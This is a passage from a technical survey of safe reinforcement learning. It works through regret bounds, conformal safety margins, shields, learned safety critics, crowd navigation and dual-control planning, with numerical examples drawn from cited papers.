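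Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode with high probability, and that its cumulative regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ is the most information the agent could gain about the environment from roughly $N\log N$ observations. Their proof divides regret into losses from imperfect planning and from takeovers. Because the best policy is safe, it triggers fewer takeovers as the model becomes more certain.

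The factor $\Gamma^{7/2}$ can make the bound very loose. Ignoring constants, the bound is smaller than $N$ only if $\Gamma$ is below $N^{1/7}$, which is about 7 for a million episodes. The guarantee therefore describes a long-run trend in environments smooth enough for $\Gamma$ to grow very slowly.

The proof also requires normally distributed noise, known limits on how fast the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and a model whose stated uncertainty covers the true dynamics. From every state, the conservative policy must cost no more than the best safe policy. The best policy must also cost strictly less than the budget, though the difference can be arbitrarily small. This excludes the case where the best policy uses the whole budget, which was the hardest case for Amani and colleagues.

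Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER in simulation on five tasks whose dynamics differed from those in which the conservative policy had trained. It stayed within the cost budget on all five, and its final return was at least as high as that of every competing method that stayed within the budget. They then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, where it chose actions 60 times per second to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five runs, the car stayed within its budget throughout training and ended with roughly twice the reward of the initial policy.

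The initial policy therefore earned no more than about half of what was safely achievable on this task. Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with its starting policy and other algorithms, but the best safe return for the real car is unknown, so it is unclear how much regret remained after training.

### How much slack the agent starts with

An agent that must never exceed its limit needs an initial safe policy. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that without one, trying any policy risks a violation. The slack of this initial policy determines how quickly the agent can learn.

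The earlier robot has a limit of 0.12 knocks per delivery. Its known policy causes 0.02, and a new policy might cause as many as 0.32. If the robot uses the new policy on one delivery in three and the known one on the rest, the average is at most 0.12. If the known policy caused 0.11 knocks instead, the robot could use the new policy on only one delivery in 21 and would collect data about it at one-seventh the rate.

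Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, worked out how much this matters. Let $\zeta_0$ be the slack of the known policy and $\zeta_{\max}$ the largest slack any policy has. Their algorithm first searches for a policy with at least half the largest slack, mixing in the known policy to stay safe. It then uses the policy it has found as the new baseline. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem, its regret is at most of order

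$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\zeta_{\max}} + \frac{1}{\zeta_0\,\zeta_{\max}}.$$

The table compares this with the bound for DOPE+, a 2025 successor to DOPE. The DOPE+ bound is of order $\sqrt{T}/\zeta_0 + 1/\zeta_0^2$. The figures are for a million episodes and a largest slack of 0.1, with all constants set to 1.

| Slack of the known policy | DOPE+ | Zuo and Stradi |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
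| 0.01 | 110,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |

If an agent can lose at most 1 per episode, it cannot lose more than 1,000,000 in total, so the DOPE+ bound in the last row provides no information.

Zuo and Stradi also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm that avoids violations can guarantee a better dependence on these quantities. To see where the first term comes from, suppose the cost of the best action is either exactly at the limit or $1/\sqrt{T}$ above it. Even $T$ noisy measurements cannot reliably distinguish the two cases. To be safe in the second case, the agent has to offset the excess with actions that have slack. Each such action offsets at most $\zeta_{\max}$, so the agent must choose them at least $1/(\zeta_{\max}\sqrt{T})$ of the time. In the first case these choices are unnecessary, and they add up to $\sqrt{T}/\zeta_{\max}$ over $T$ episodes. The second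 term arises because an agent with little initial slack can rarely try anything new.

This result applies to limits on the expected cost of each episode, with losses that may change arbitrarily between episodes. It doesn't cover a mask that checks every action separately, because under such a mask a cautious action can't make up for a risky one.

Less is known about problems with very many states. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) proves a regret bound of order $K^{3/4}$ over $K$ rounds that does not depend on the number of states. Constraint violations have a bound of the same order, so the result does not rule them out. For a million rounds, $K^{3/4}$ is about 32,000. The best possible rate is still unknown.

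### Measuring regret against a mentor

An agent may also have to learn in one continuous run, without resets and without knowing which mistakes are irreversible. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) give such an agent one or more mentors, which may be human operators or trusted AI policies, and compare its performance with the best mentor's.

The agent considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights as it learns. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designer makes the agent treat a reward of $-L$ as possible too. After many good rewards, the agent predicts that they will continue in familiar situations. In an unfamiliar situation it cannot rule out $-L$, so it predicts a lower value. If that value is −1 or lower, a mentor takes over.

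$L$ works like a safety margin. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever, and the remaining probability to receiving the maximum reward of 1, its predicted value is $1 - (L+1)p$. A mentor takes over when $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is 1% for $L = 199$ and 0.1% for $L = 1{,}999$.

Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried. In the main theorem, a takeover starts at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps. The share of time under mentor control eventually approaches zero, but this can take a very long time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a takeover at step one million lasts 230 steps and follows about 100 steps of the agent's own control, so mentors still act about 70% of the time. At step one billion, the share is about 26%.

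Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the squared gaps between the best mentor's value and the agent's add up to at most order $T^{2/3}\log T$ over $T$ steps. Squaring makes small gaps count for less, since a gap of 0.1 adds only 0.01. The result therefore gives a weaker bound on the sum of the unsquared gaps, about $T^{5/6}$ ignoring logarithmic factors, though the average gap still falls to zero. For a million steps, $T^{5/6}$ is 100,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

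Each gap compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position. If the agent has already caused irreversible damage, the mentor may do no better from there, so the gap can be small. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore prove a separate safety result. If $L$ is large enough, the agent's own policy is never the first to cause an event that a short program could detect. Each extra bit in that program's length doubles the $L$ required. The main terms of the regret bound grow with the square of $L$, so each extra bit roughly quadruples them.

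An agent can match its best mentor and still have high margin regret. If every mentor at a busy junction waits for a 10-second gap when 6 seconds would be safe, an agent that does the same has no regret relative to the best mentor, although Adams' formula puts the unnecessary delay at 43 seconds per turn. With a large enough $L$, the agent will not be the first to try a shorter gap, since "turned into a gap of less than 10 seconds" is an easy event to recognise. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent cannot tell good novelty from bad and so loses some harmless actions. They suggest adding more adventurous mentors, provided someone can first establish that those mentors are safe.

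## Predictions with calibrated and adaptive uncertainty

A margin can shrink with experience only if the prediction module's uncertainty estimates are accurate. They should be calibrated, so that a 99% prediction region contains the outcome 99% of the time. But a module could be perfectly calibrated without using sensor data, by giving the same wide region for every car. Its regions should therefore also be sharp, meaning as small as calibration allows, so that they are large only in hard situations.

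### Why one margin for every situation wastes time

Suppose nine of ten junctions lie on straight roads, where errors in forecast arrival times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. The tenth lies near a side road, where drivers often change speed and the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds. A turn takes five seconds, and the engineer accepts a 1% chance that a car arrives earlier than the margin allows. The table uses Adams' formula for heavy traffic and assumes the car visits all ten junctions equally often.

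| Margin | Average wait | Margin fails on straight roads | Margin fails near the side road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 s everywhere | 30.7 s | almost never | 1% |
| 1.9 s everywhere | 16.3 s | almost never | 10% |
| 0.7 s on straight roads, 3.5 s near the side road | 11.5 s | 1% | 1% |

The 3.5-second margin suits the hard junction but adds 21 seconds to every turn at the other nine. The 1.9-second margin is calibrated on average, since a 10% failure rate at one junction in ten comes to 1% overall. But it makes the car wait longer than the separate margins do, and it exposes people at the hard junction to ten times the accepted risk.

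### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a margin without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose the module has forecast ten arrivals, and the engineer scores each by how many seconds earlier than forecast the car arrived. From lowest to highest, the scores are −1.2, −0.8, −0.5, −0.3, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.9.

With $n$ past scores and an accepted failure rate of $\delta$, the margin is the score with rank

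$$q = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a failure rate of 20%, $q$ is 8.8 rounded up to 9, so the margin is the ninth score, 1.1 seconds. For 10%, it is the tenth, 1.9 seconds. For 5%, the formula asks for the eleventh of ten scores, so ten errors are too few to support any finite margin. A 1% failure rate needs at least 99 past errors.

The method works if the ten old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the eleven is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 11, so it is no larger than the ninth-smallest old score with probability 9/11, or 82%, which meets the 80% target.

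With 99 normally distributed errors, the 1% margin is the largest error, which averages about 2.5 standard deviations. This is close to the exact value of 2.33 and far below the 9.95 that Cantelli's inequality requires. But a single unusual observation then determines the whole margin.

The guarantee holds on average over all situations, so the 1.9-second margin in the junction example would satisfy it. One remedy is to divide each error by the module's estimate of the spread, rank the resulting scores, and multiply the chosen score by the estimate for the current situation. If the estimates are right, this gives margins of 0.7 seconds on straight roads and 3.5 seconds near the side road. Another is to calibrate each type of junction separately, but then each type needs its own 99 errors.

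A learning agent can break the assumption of exchangeability. If engineers collect past errors while the car waits for 10-second gaps, those errors may not represent the ones that occur when it starts taking 6-second gaps.

Even when the traffic stays the same, acting on forecasts can also make the margin fail more often in permitted turns than in approaches overall. The mask permits a turn only when the forecast arrival is late enough, and forecasts that pass this test are more likely than others to overestimate the arrival time. Suppose the margin fails in 1% of all approaches and the mask permits a turn in 5% of them. If all the failures fall within that 5%, the margin fails in a fifth of the permitted turns.

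Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects the margin as errors come in. A common version keeps a working failure rate $\alpha_t$, uses it to pick the rank, and updates it by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\delta - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the margin just failed and 0 otherwise. With $\delta = 2\%$ and a step size $\eta$ of 0.005, each success raises $\alpha$ by 0.0001, which narrows the margin, and each failure lowers it by 0.0049. The two balance at 49 successes per failure, which is the 2% target. This controls the long-run share of failures even if conditions change, but the failures may still cluster on a single icy night.

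### Inferring friction from recent movements

Some uncertainty is about facts that the module could estimate, such as floor friction. A robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.29 metres to stop if it can brake at 1.7 metres per second squared, but 1.67 metres if a slippery floor limits braking to 0.3. A filter without an estimate of the friction has to allow for the longer distance everywhere.

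Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built a shield that infers such properties from the robot's latest movements. It forecasts with a function encoder, which writes the next state as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t).$$

The functions $g_i$ are neural networks that the researchers trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The weights $b_i$ describe the robot's current surroundings. The robot computes them by fitting the sum to its recent movements, which takes one small matrix calculation and no retraining. The policy also receives the weights, so it can drive differently on a slippery floor.

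If the robot is far enough from every obstacle, it follows its policy. Otherwise the shield samples several actions from the policy, forecasts the result of each, and subtracts twice the conformal margin $\Gamma_t$ from the predicted clearance, once for the robot's position and once for the obstacle's. An action predicted to exceed the required distance by 0.5 metres passes if $\Gamma_t$ is 0.2 metres and fails if it is 0.3. The shield picks at random among the safest actions that pass. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest safety score. Because the shield ranks actions by safety alone, its replacements can reduce return even if the margin is exactly right.

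Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of steps at which no action passes. They set $\delta$ to 2%. If some action always passes, the bound allows 20 violations in 1,000 steps, and if none passes at a tenth of the steps, it allows 118. Lowering $\delta$ does not necessarily tighten the bound, because a wider margin leaves more steps without a permitted action. The proof also assumes that the margin really fails at no more than the stated rate.

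The researchers tested two simulated robots on four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and driving in a circle. Gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping varied between episodes. They trained each method three times and compared their system with six safe-learning algorithms that received the true values of these hidden parameters. Their full system also adds a term to the training objective that steers the policy away from actions with high expected cost. In their plots, the full system had fewer safety violations than most of these algorithms and competitive returns, including in tests with parameters outside the training range and extra obstacles.

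The results are less clear in a more detailed table. With ten sampled actions, the full system had fewer violations than its base algorithm, RCPO, in four of the eight combinations of robot and task, and more in the other four. Its return was lower than RCPO's in five. On the car-like robot's goal task, violations occurred in 1.8% of steps, compared with 2.2% for RCPO, but the return was 13.7 compared with 15.6. On the simpler robot's button task, the full system had both a higher violation rate (2.0% compared with 1.7%) and a lower return (8.2 compared with 9.0). Sampling more actions did not help consistently, which Kwon and colleagues attribute mainly to large prediction errors that misranked the actions.

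In one case, the extra training term had a large effect on its own. Adding it to another algorithm, without any shield, cut violations in the simpler robot's circle task from 13.4% to 2.2% of steps and lowered the return from 30.9 to 26.1.

### Risk estimates that become too cautious

Many agents learn their estimates of risk instead of calculating them from a forecast. A safety critic is a neural network that estimates the future cost of an action, such as the expected number of collisions. Early in training, its data include few collisions and it may underestimate the danger, so designers often train it to overestimate. The resulting *conservative* critic can assign nearly the same high cost to every action. Because the policy improves by shifting its actions toward lower predicted cost, a flat estimate gives it no direction in which to improve.

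In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) designed the Uncertain Safety Critic to overestimate cost mainly where it lacks data. For each training example, they calculate a score $u$ that measures how strongly the prediction depends on parameters that the data have not determined well. They then multiply the usual penalty for low cost estimates by $\log(1+u)$, and double it if the predicted cost is above average. The penalty almost disappears in well-explored, safe regions.

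A refinement step then reduces the uncertainty. For the most uncertain examples, the method computes an artificial cost as a weighted average over nearby examples that the critic predicts confidently, with closer ones counting more. If one neighbour is at distance 1 with a cost of 0.2 and another is at distance 3 with a cost of 1.0, the artificial cost is 0.4. The average cannot exceed the highest neighbouring cost, so the method would miss a narrow hazard between two safe examples until the agent ran into it. Limiting how far each refinement can move the critic reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

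In a driving task with 20 hazards, the new critic followed the true slope of the cost much more closely. Its mean squared error was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for a conservative one. Bethell and colleagues call its uncertainty well calibrated because larger uncertainty scores went with larger errors. That shows the scores are in the right order, but they must also be the right size to set a safety margin, and scores ten times too small would be in the same order.

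The table shows average results from ten test runs after training. The budget is the cost that the designer allows per episode.

| Task | Budget | Conservative critic: reward | Conservative critic: cost | Uncertain critic: reward | Uncertain critic: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 9 hazards | 1 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Reach a goal, 20 hazards | 5 | 9.4 | 27.0 | 9.5 | 20.3 |
| Press a button, 8 hazards | 5 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 15.9 |
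| Press a button, 14 hazards | 5 | 6.3 | 14.1 | 8.5 | 13.6 |
| Move a robot arm | 5 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Run below a speed limit | 0.1 | 8.7 | 16.0 | 5.4 | 0.2 |

Removing false blocks should raise reward at about the same cost, and this clearly happened only in the harder button task. In the easier button task, reward rose by 62% but cost doubled, so the agent may have earned the extra reward by taking more risk. In the speed-limit task, cost fell almost to zero and reward fell by more than a third. In the remaining three tasks, violations fell and reward stayed the same. Costs varied widely between runs, and in three tasks the agents far exceeded the cost budget with both critics, so none of these comparisons measures margin regret directly.

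The new critic overcame one severe form of caution. Its agent completed both button tasks in every test run, while the conservative critic's agent completed them in 70% and 80% of runs. PID-Lag, an agent with an adjustable penalty for violations, had no violations on either task, but it never pressed the button.

Bethell and colleagues summarise the improvement as about 40% fewer violations, as does the 2026 conference version of *Safe But Not Sorry*. This figure is relative to an agent with no safety mechanism, during training on the easier button task. Average cost on that task was 6.0, compared with 5.6 for the conservative critic.

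### A shield that learns how the machine moves

A shield can also learn the model it uses for its safety check. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to predict how a machine will move. The predicted uncertainty is large where the shield has little data and shrinks as data accumulate, so the safety margin adapts to each state.

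As in model predictive shielding, the shield allows an action only if a backup controller could then return the machine to a known safe set of states. The designer supplies both the controller and the set. The shield surrounds each forecast position with an ellipsoid that widens with the uncertainty. It allows the action if every ellipsoid stays clear of danger and the last one lies inside the safe set.

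The shield calculates the ellipsoids directly, which is much faster than simulating many futures. Confirming by simulation that a risk is below 0.01% would take about 46,000 samples without a failure. In a test with a pole balanced on a cart, the direct calculation for 100 steps took 6.5 seconds, while drawing just 5,000 samples took 116 seconds.

The drawback is that this approach assumes the forecast errors are close to normal. In Goodall and Belardinelli's technical appendix, the predictions for the obstacle-avoidance tasks failed a test of symmetry at every step from 12 to 20. An event with a probability of 0.01% would also occur, on average, only 0.5 times in the 5,000 samples used for each test, so the samples provide almost no information about the tail that the guarantee depends on. The size of the ellipsoids is another weakness. They extend 3.7 standard deviations, which leaves out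 0.01% of a normal distribution in one direction, but in four dimensions an ellipsoid of that size leaves out about 0.8%. The 0.01% figure still holds for crossing a single flat boundary, but not for leaving the ellipsoid.

By the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations in any of ten tasks. It had some early on, before the model was well calibrated, and its first data came from random actions. The guarantee therefore does not cover this early period.

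Goodall and Belardinelli compared the learned shield's returns with those of two shields that knew the exact dynamics and ran without noise, including the planner-based shield by Banerjee and colleagues. In the hardest obstacle task, the agent with the learned shield earned 15.5 and the agent with the planner-based shield earned 11.3. When the cart had to keep moving at a set speed while balancing the pole, they earned 30.7 and 65.1, respectively. An agent with only a penalty for violations earned 171 on that task but stayed safe in just 81% of episodes.

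Better calibration would probably have helped little in a task with a hopping robot. The shield overrode the agent at every step, and the robot earned only the 1,000 points available for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and the small set of states they could verify for it.

### Exploring beyond the shield

Safety and learning conflict most when the shield blocks the actions it needs data about. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies this in environments where the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent counts the outcomes of each action and calculates an interval for every probability. A robust shield uses the worst values in the intervals, as in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement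 Learning* (2026), which works from a fixed dataset. An optimistic shield uses the best values. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic one permits it.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, shows how much data a robust shield may need. After $n$ trials, and with a 0.1% chance of error, it puts the true probability within

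$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.001)}{2n}}$$

of the observed frequency. For a risk limit of 5%, the agent would have to try an action about 1,520 times without a single failure before the shield permitted it. At first every action looks equally bad, and the shield permits those closest to the safest. But once one action in a state passes the test, the shield blocks all the untried ones, even if they are perfectly safe.

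Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield at 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions, including the blocked ones. In a state with four actions, it tries a particular blocked action on 1.25% of its visits, so collecting 1,520 trials takes about 122,000 visits. The researchers' preferred method has no such guarantee but narrows its intervals much faster. If it starts with no information about an action, 190 trials without a failure are enough, which takes about 15,000 visits.

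The agent missed better routes in two of the five environments when it explored only permitted actions. Random choices that include blocked actions are risky, though, because some of those actions really are dangerous.

In one of those environments, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in, and the results nearly isolate the return lost to an uncertain model. The agent earned 19.9 and failed in 4.5% of episodes with a shield calculated from the true probabilities, compared with 8.3 and 3.9% with the adaptive robust shield. Both shields apply the same rule, so most of the 11.6-point difference probably comes from the wider intervals and their effect on learning. Without a shield, the agent earned 30.4 but failed in 99.2% of episodes.

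Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. In the gravity task, updating every 250 episodes gave a return of −2.3, while updating every 2,000 gave 12.9 but more failures. In a task where the agent has to walk around a predator, frequent updates reduced both return and safety. Each update can also change which actions are available, and in several environments returns dropped after the first update while the policy adjusted.

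Caution about unfamiliar actions can increase danger. In an aircraft task, the robust shield kept the agent on a route that looked relatively safe because the agent had flown it often. Other routes had wider intervals, so the shield blocked them even where they might have been safer. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it later, which would move more of the risk to the beginning of training.

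### The uncertainty that remains

More data and better calibration cannot remove the randomness of the outcome itself. Near the side road in the junction example, the standard deviation of 1.5 seconds might combine 0.9 seconds from poor speed measurements with 1.2 seconds from drivers' unpredictable behaviour, since $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 1.2^2} = 1.5$. Perfect speed measurements would reduce the 1% margin from 3.5 seconds to 2.8 and the average wait in heavy traffic from 30.7 seconds to 23.4.

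A narrower margin would fail more than 1% of the time, so even the best safe policy with the same information has to keep the 2.8 seconds. The remaining wait is therefore not margin regret.

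## Predicting how others react and what the agent will learn

Some of the variation in how drivers and pedestrians move comes from their reactions to the agent. For example, an oncoming driver may slow down because the agent's car has started to turn. A module that forecasts each driver as if the agent were absent cannot account for these reactions, so it can block safe actions even if its forecasts are calibrated and sharp.

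### The frozen robot

This problem is most visible in robots moving through crowds. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe the "freezing robot" problem. When the surroundings become too complex, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops where it is or makes needless evasive movements.

Suppose five people walk towards a robot side by side, 2 metres apart, in a hall 10 metres wide. The module forecasts each person separately, and the standard deviation of their sideways position grows by 0.3 metres per second. After four seconds, a 95% interval extends about 2.4 metres to either side of each person. The five intervals cover the whole width of the hall, so the mask allows the robot only to wait.

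More precise forecasts may not be enough to keep a robot from freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) separates two causes. One is an "uncertainty explosion" like the one in the hall. The other is the lack of any model of cooperation, which can freeze a robot even if it knows exactly where everyone else will walk.

Even with perfect forecasts, the mask would block every gap between people in the hall. The gaps are 1.5 metres wide, and a robot 0.6 metres wide that must keep half a metre clear on each side needs 1.6 metres. If a person in the robot's place walked towards a gap, the people on either side would each move over by 5 centimetres or more. If they would do the same for the robot, the mask has made a false block.

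The argument holds more generally. Let $J(f_R, f)$ be the cost of the robot's path $f_R$ when the other people take the paths $f$, and let the forecast of $f$ ignore the robot. Then

$$\min_{f_R} \mathbb{E}[J(f_R, f)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{f_R} J(f_R, f)\right].$$

The left side is the lowest expected cost of any path the robot could commit to now. The right side is the average cost if the robot knew how everyone would move before choosing its path. In a very dense crowd, the right side is high, and better forecasts of the same kind cannot bring the cost below it.

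### Forecasting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to forecast the paths of the robot and the people jointly. Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, write the joint forecast as

$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\psi(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n) \prod_{i} p(f_i \mid z).$$

Each factor $p(f_i \mid z)$ is an ordinary forecast for one walker, including the robot, given the observations $z$. The function $\psi$ lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two walkers come close together, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For two walkers at distance $d$ at a given moment, $\psi$ contains the factor

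$$1 - \alpha\, e^{-d/(2h^2)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect and $h$ its range. With $\alpha = 1$ and $2h^2 = 0.5$ metres, a distance of 0.5 metres multiplies the probability by 0.63 and a distance of 1.5 metres by 0.95. If the robot enters a gap, futures in which its neighbours move apart therefore become more likely than futures in which they walk straight on. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path, and repeats the calculation with new observations.

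Trautman and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to travel 6 metres through the crowd. They collected 488 runs over about three months. Their extended version of the model also allowed for uncertainty about each person's destination, such as the pizza counter or the soda fountain. At densities near one person per square metre, the extended version performed about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner without a cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the extended version and more than twice as often as the basic joint model. A reactive planner of a type common in tour-guide robots failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

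The cooperation depended on people noticing the robot. In crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, people hardly noticed the first version, so the researchers enlarged it to the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet for a face. An operator also stayed within a few metres for emergency stops, which probably influenced how people moved.

In the cafeteria model, the researchers chose the form of $\psi$ by hand. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) instead learns the joint forecast from recordings of pedestrians, which is meant to produce more natural paths. In *Frozone* (2020), Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues avoid relying on cooperation. Their algorithm predicts where the robot could freeze or get in people's way, and steers around that zone. They report over 80% less freezing than with earlier methods in challenging scenarios. But steering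 around a zone requires free space beside it, and the hall in the example has none.

### When the forecast depends on the agent's plan

A mask has to judge several possible actions, so it needs a forecast of how others would respond to each one. For an action $a$, the risk is

$$P(\text{collision} \mid a) = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega \mid a)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{collision under } a \text{ and } \omega],$$

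where $\omega$ stands for the others' movements. A module that ignores reactions uses the same $P(\omega)$ for every action. Conditioning on the action can remove false blocks, because an oncoming driver is more likely to brake if the car turns than if it waits. But if the model overestimates how often drivers brake, the mask will permit turns that end in collisions.

A model can make this mistake even if it fits its training data perfectly. Suppose engineers record 1,000 encounters in which a waiting car might pull out. The oncoming driver is willing to give way in 900 and unwilling in 100. People in the waiting cars can usually tell which from a glance or a slight change in speed, so they pull out in 450 of the 900 cases and in only one of the 100. The oncoming driver gave way in 450 of the 451 recorded cases where the car pulled out, so a model trained on those cases would estimate a 0.2%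 risk of meeting an unwilling driver. An agent that cannot detect the same cues and always pulls out would meet one 10% of the time, 45 times as often.

Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated planners that rely on a single guess about another driver. An autonomous car had to overtake a human-driven one without knowing which lane the driver preferred or how attentive the driver was. In one trial, a planner that acted on its most likely estimate followed an unsafe path. A second planner, which matched its strategy to its best guess about the driver's strategy, stayed behind for the full 10 seconds although the driver would have made room. Relying on one guess can therefore cause a collision or a needless delay. These are single trials, and the planners' errors concerned the driver's intentions in general, so the trials do not measure how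 often a model overestimates people's reactions.

### Plans that can branch

A safety check can also be too strict because it ignores what the agent will learn. A plan fixed in advance must be safe in every possible future. But if the agent has recourse, meaning it can choose later actions after making new observations, each branch of its plan only has to be safe in the futures that lead to that branch.

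Suppose a car is 30 metres from a crossing and travelling at 10 metres per second, so it will arrive in three seconds. A pedestrian at the kerb has a 10% chance of crossing and will otherwise stay there. If the pedestrian crosses, the road will be clear again after eight seconds. One second from now, the car will detect whether the pedestrian is crossing.

A fixed plan has to be safe if the pedestrian crosses, so the car must not arrive before eight seconds have passed. It loses five seconds on every approach, even though the pedestrian usually stays. (This ignores the time the car needs to speed up again.)

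A branching plan keeps the car at 10 metres per second for the first second and then divides:

- **The pedestrian stays.** The car drives on and loses no time.
- **The pedestrian crosses.** The car brakes. It is 20 metres from the crossing, and at 5 metres per second squared it can stop within 10. It loses five seconds.

The average loss falls from 5 seconds to 0.5, with no increase in risk. A mask that accepts only fixed plans would incur the 4.5-second difference as margin regret.

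The saving depends on the car still being able to stop when the information arrives. At its present speed, it must start braking within two seconds. If ice limits its braking to 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop and must start braking within half a second, before it knows what the pedestrian will do. It would therefore have to slow down in advance to keep the second branch safe.

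The observation must also be reliable. If the car mistakes 1% of crossing pedestrians for ones who are staying put, then under the branching plan it drives at a pedestrian in 0.1% of approaches. A planner that treats future observations as perfect would miss this risk.

The mask in the intersection study evaluated fixed plans, since it checked each acceleration as if the agent would hold it for the whole turn. Model predictive shielding already allows a plan to branch in one way, by switching to its backup policy.

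### Acting in order to learn

In the crossing example, the car gets the information whatever it does, but often an agent has to act to get it. Control theorists use the term "dual control" for actions that serve the task and also reduce uncertainty about something hidden, such as another driver's willingness to give way.

Suppose a car could overtake another whose driver is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to make room. Overtaking saves 6 seconds if the driver is willing, and a failed attempt loses 10 seconds. Trying immediately has an expected value of $0.5 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 10 = -2$ seconds, so the car should stay behind.

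The car could first edge towards the other lane, which costs half a second. A willing driver responds by slowing down 80% of the time, and an unwilling one 10% of the time. If the driver slows down, the probability of willingness rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 89\%,$$

and overtaking becomes worthwhile. If the driver does not slow down, the car stays behind. The expected value is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 6 - 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 10 - 0.5 = 1.4$ seconds. A planner that ignores future learning would count only the half-second cost and never edge out.

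In "explicit" dual control, the agent's objective includes a bonus for gathering information. The designer has to choose its size, and the agent may collect information that changes none of its decisions. Hu and Fisac use an "implicit" method. Their planner builds a tree of possible futures and updates its beliefs about the driver along each branch, so information has value only if it leads to better decisions later. To limit computation, the planner stops branching the tree after a few steps.

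They tested the planner on overtaking and on an intersection with a pedestrian, running 100 simulated trials for each setting of each planner. It had a better trade-off between cost and collisions than an explicit method and three planners that did not plan to learn. Its collision rate stayed below 15% even at the least cautious setting, but that is far too high for real roads. This version had no shield, only penalties for unsafe states. The simulated people followed the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planner used to predict them, which probably made prediction easier than in real traffic.

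### Planning around the shield

A shield prevents collisions, but it can trigger an emergency manoeuvre when the agent's car edges towards another. In *SHARP*, Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021) designed a planner that accounts for possible future shield interventions, but they assumed that other people ignore the robot. In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*, Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023) removed this assumption and combined the approach with dual control. Isele also led the intersection study.

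The new planner had no collisions in 50 simulated overtaking trials and 50 at the intersection. Its average cost was 19% lower for overtaking and 25% lower at the intersection than that of the unshielded dual planner at its safest setting. The unshielded planner had to avoid collisions through wide margins and heavy penalties, so these reductions reflect both the shield and the planning around it.

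Another test separates the two effects and shows what happens when people do not react. Hu and colleagues replayed 50 human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A replayed driver follows the recorded path whatever the robot does, so any planner that relied on a reaction was wrong. All planners had shields, and no collisions occurred.

| Planner, with a shield | Typical cost |
|---|---|
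| Dual control, plans around the shield | 1.09 |
| Dual control | 1.35 |
| Explicit dual control | 1.57 |
| Branching plan, no planned learning | 1.81 |
| Acts on its most likely estimate | 1.89 |

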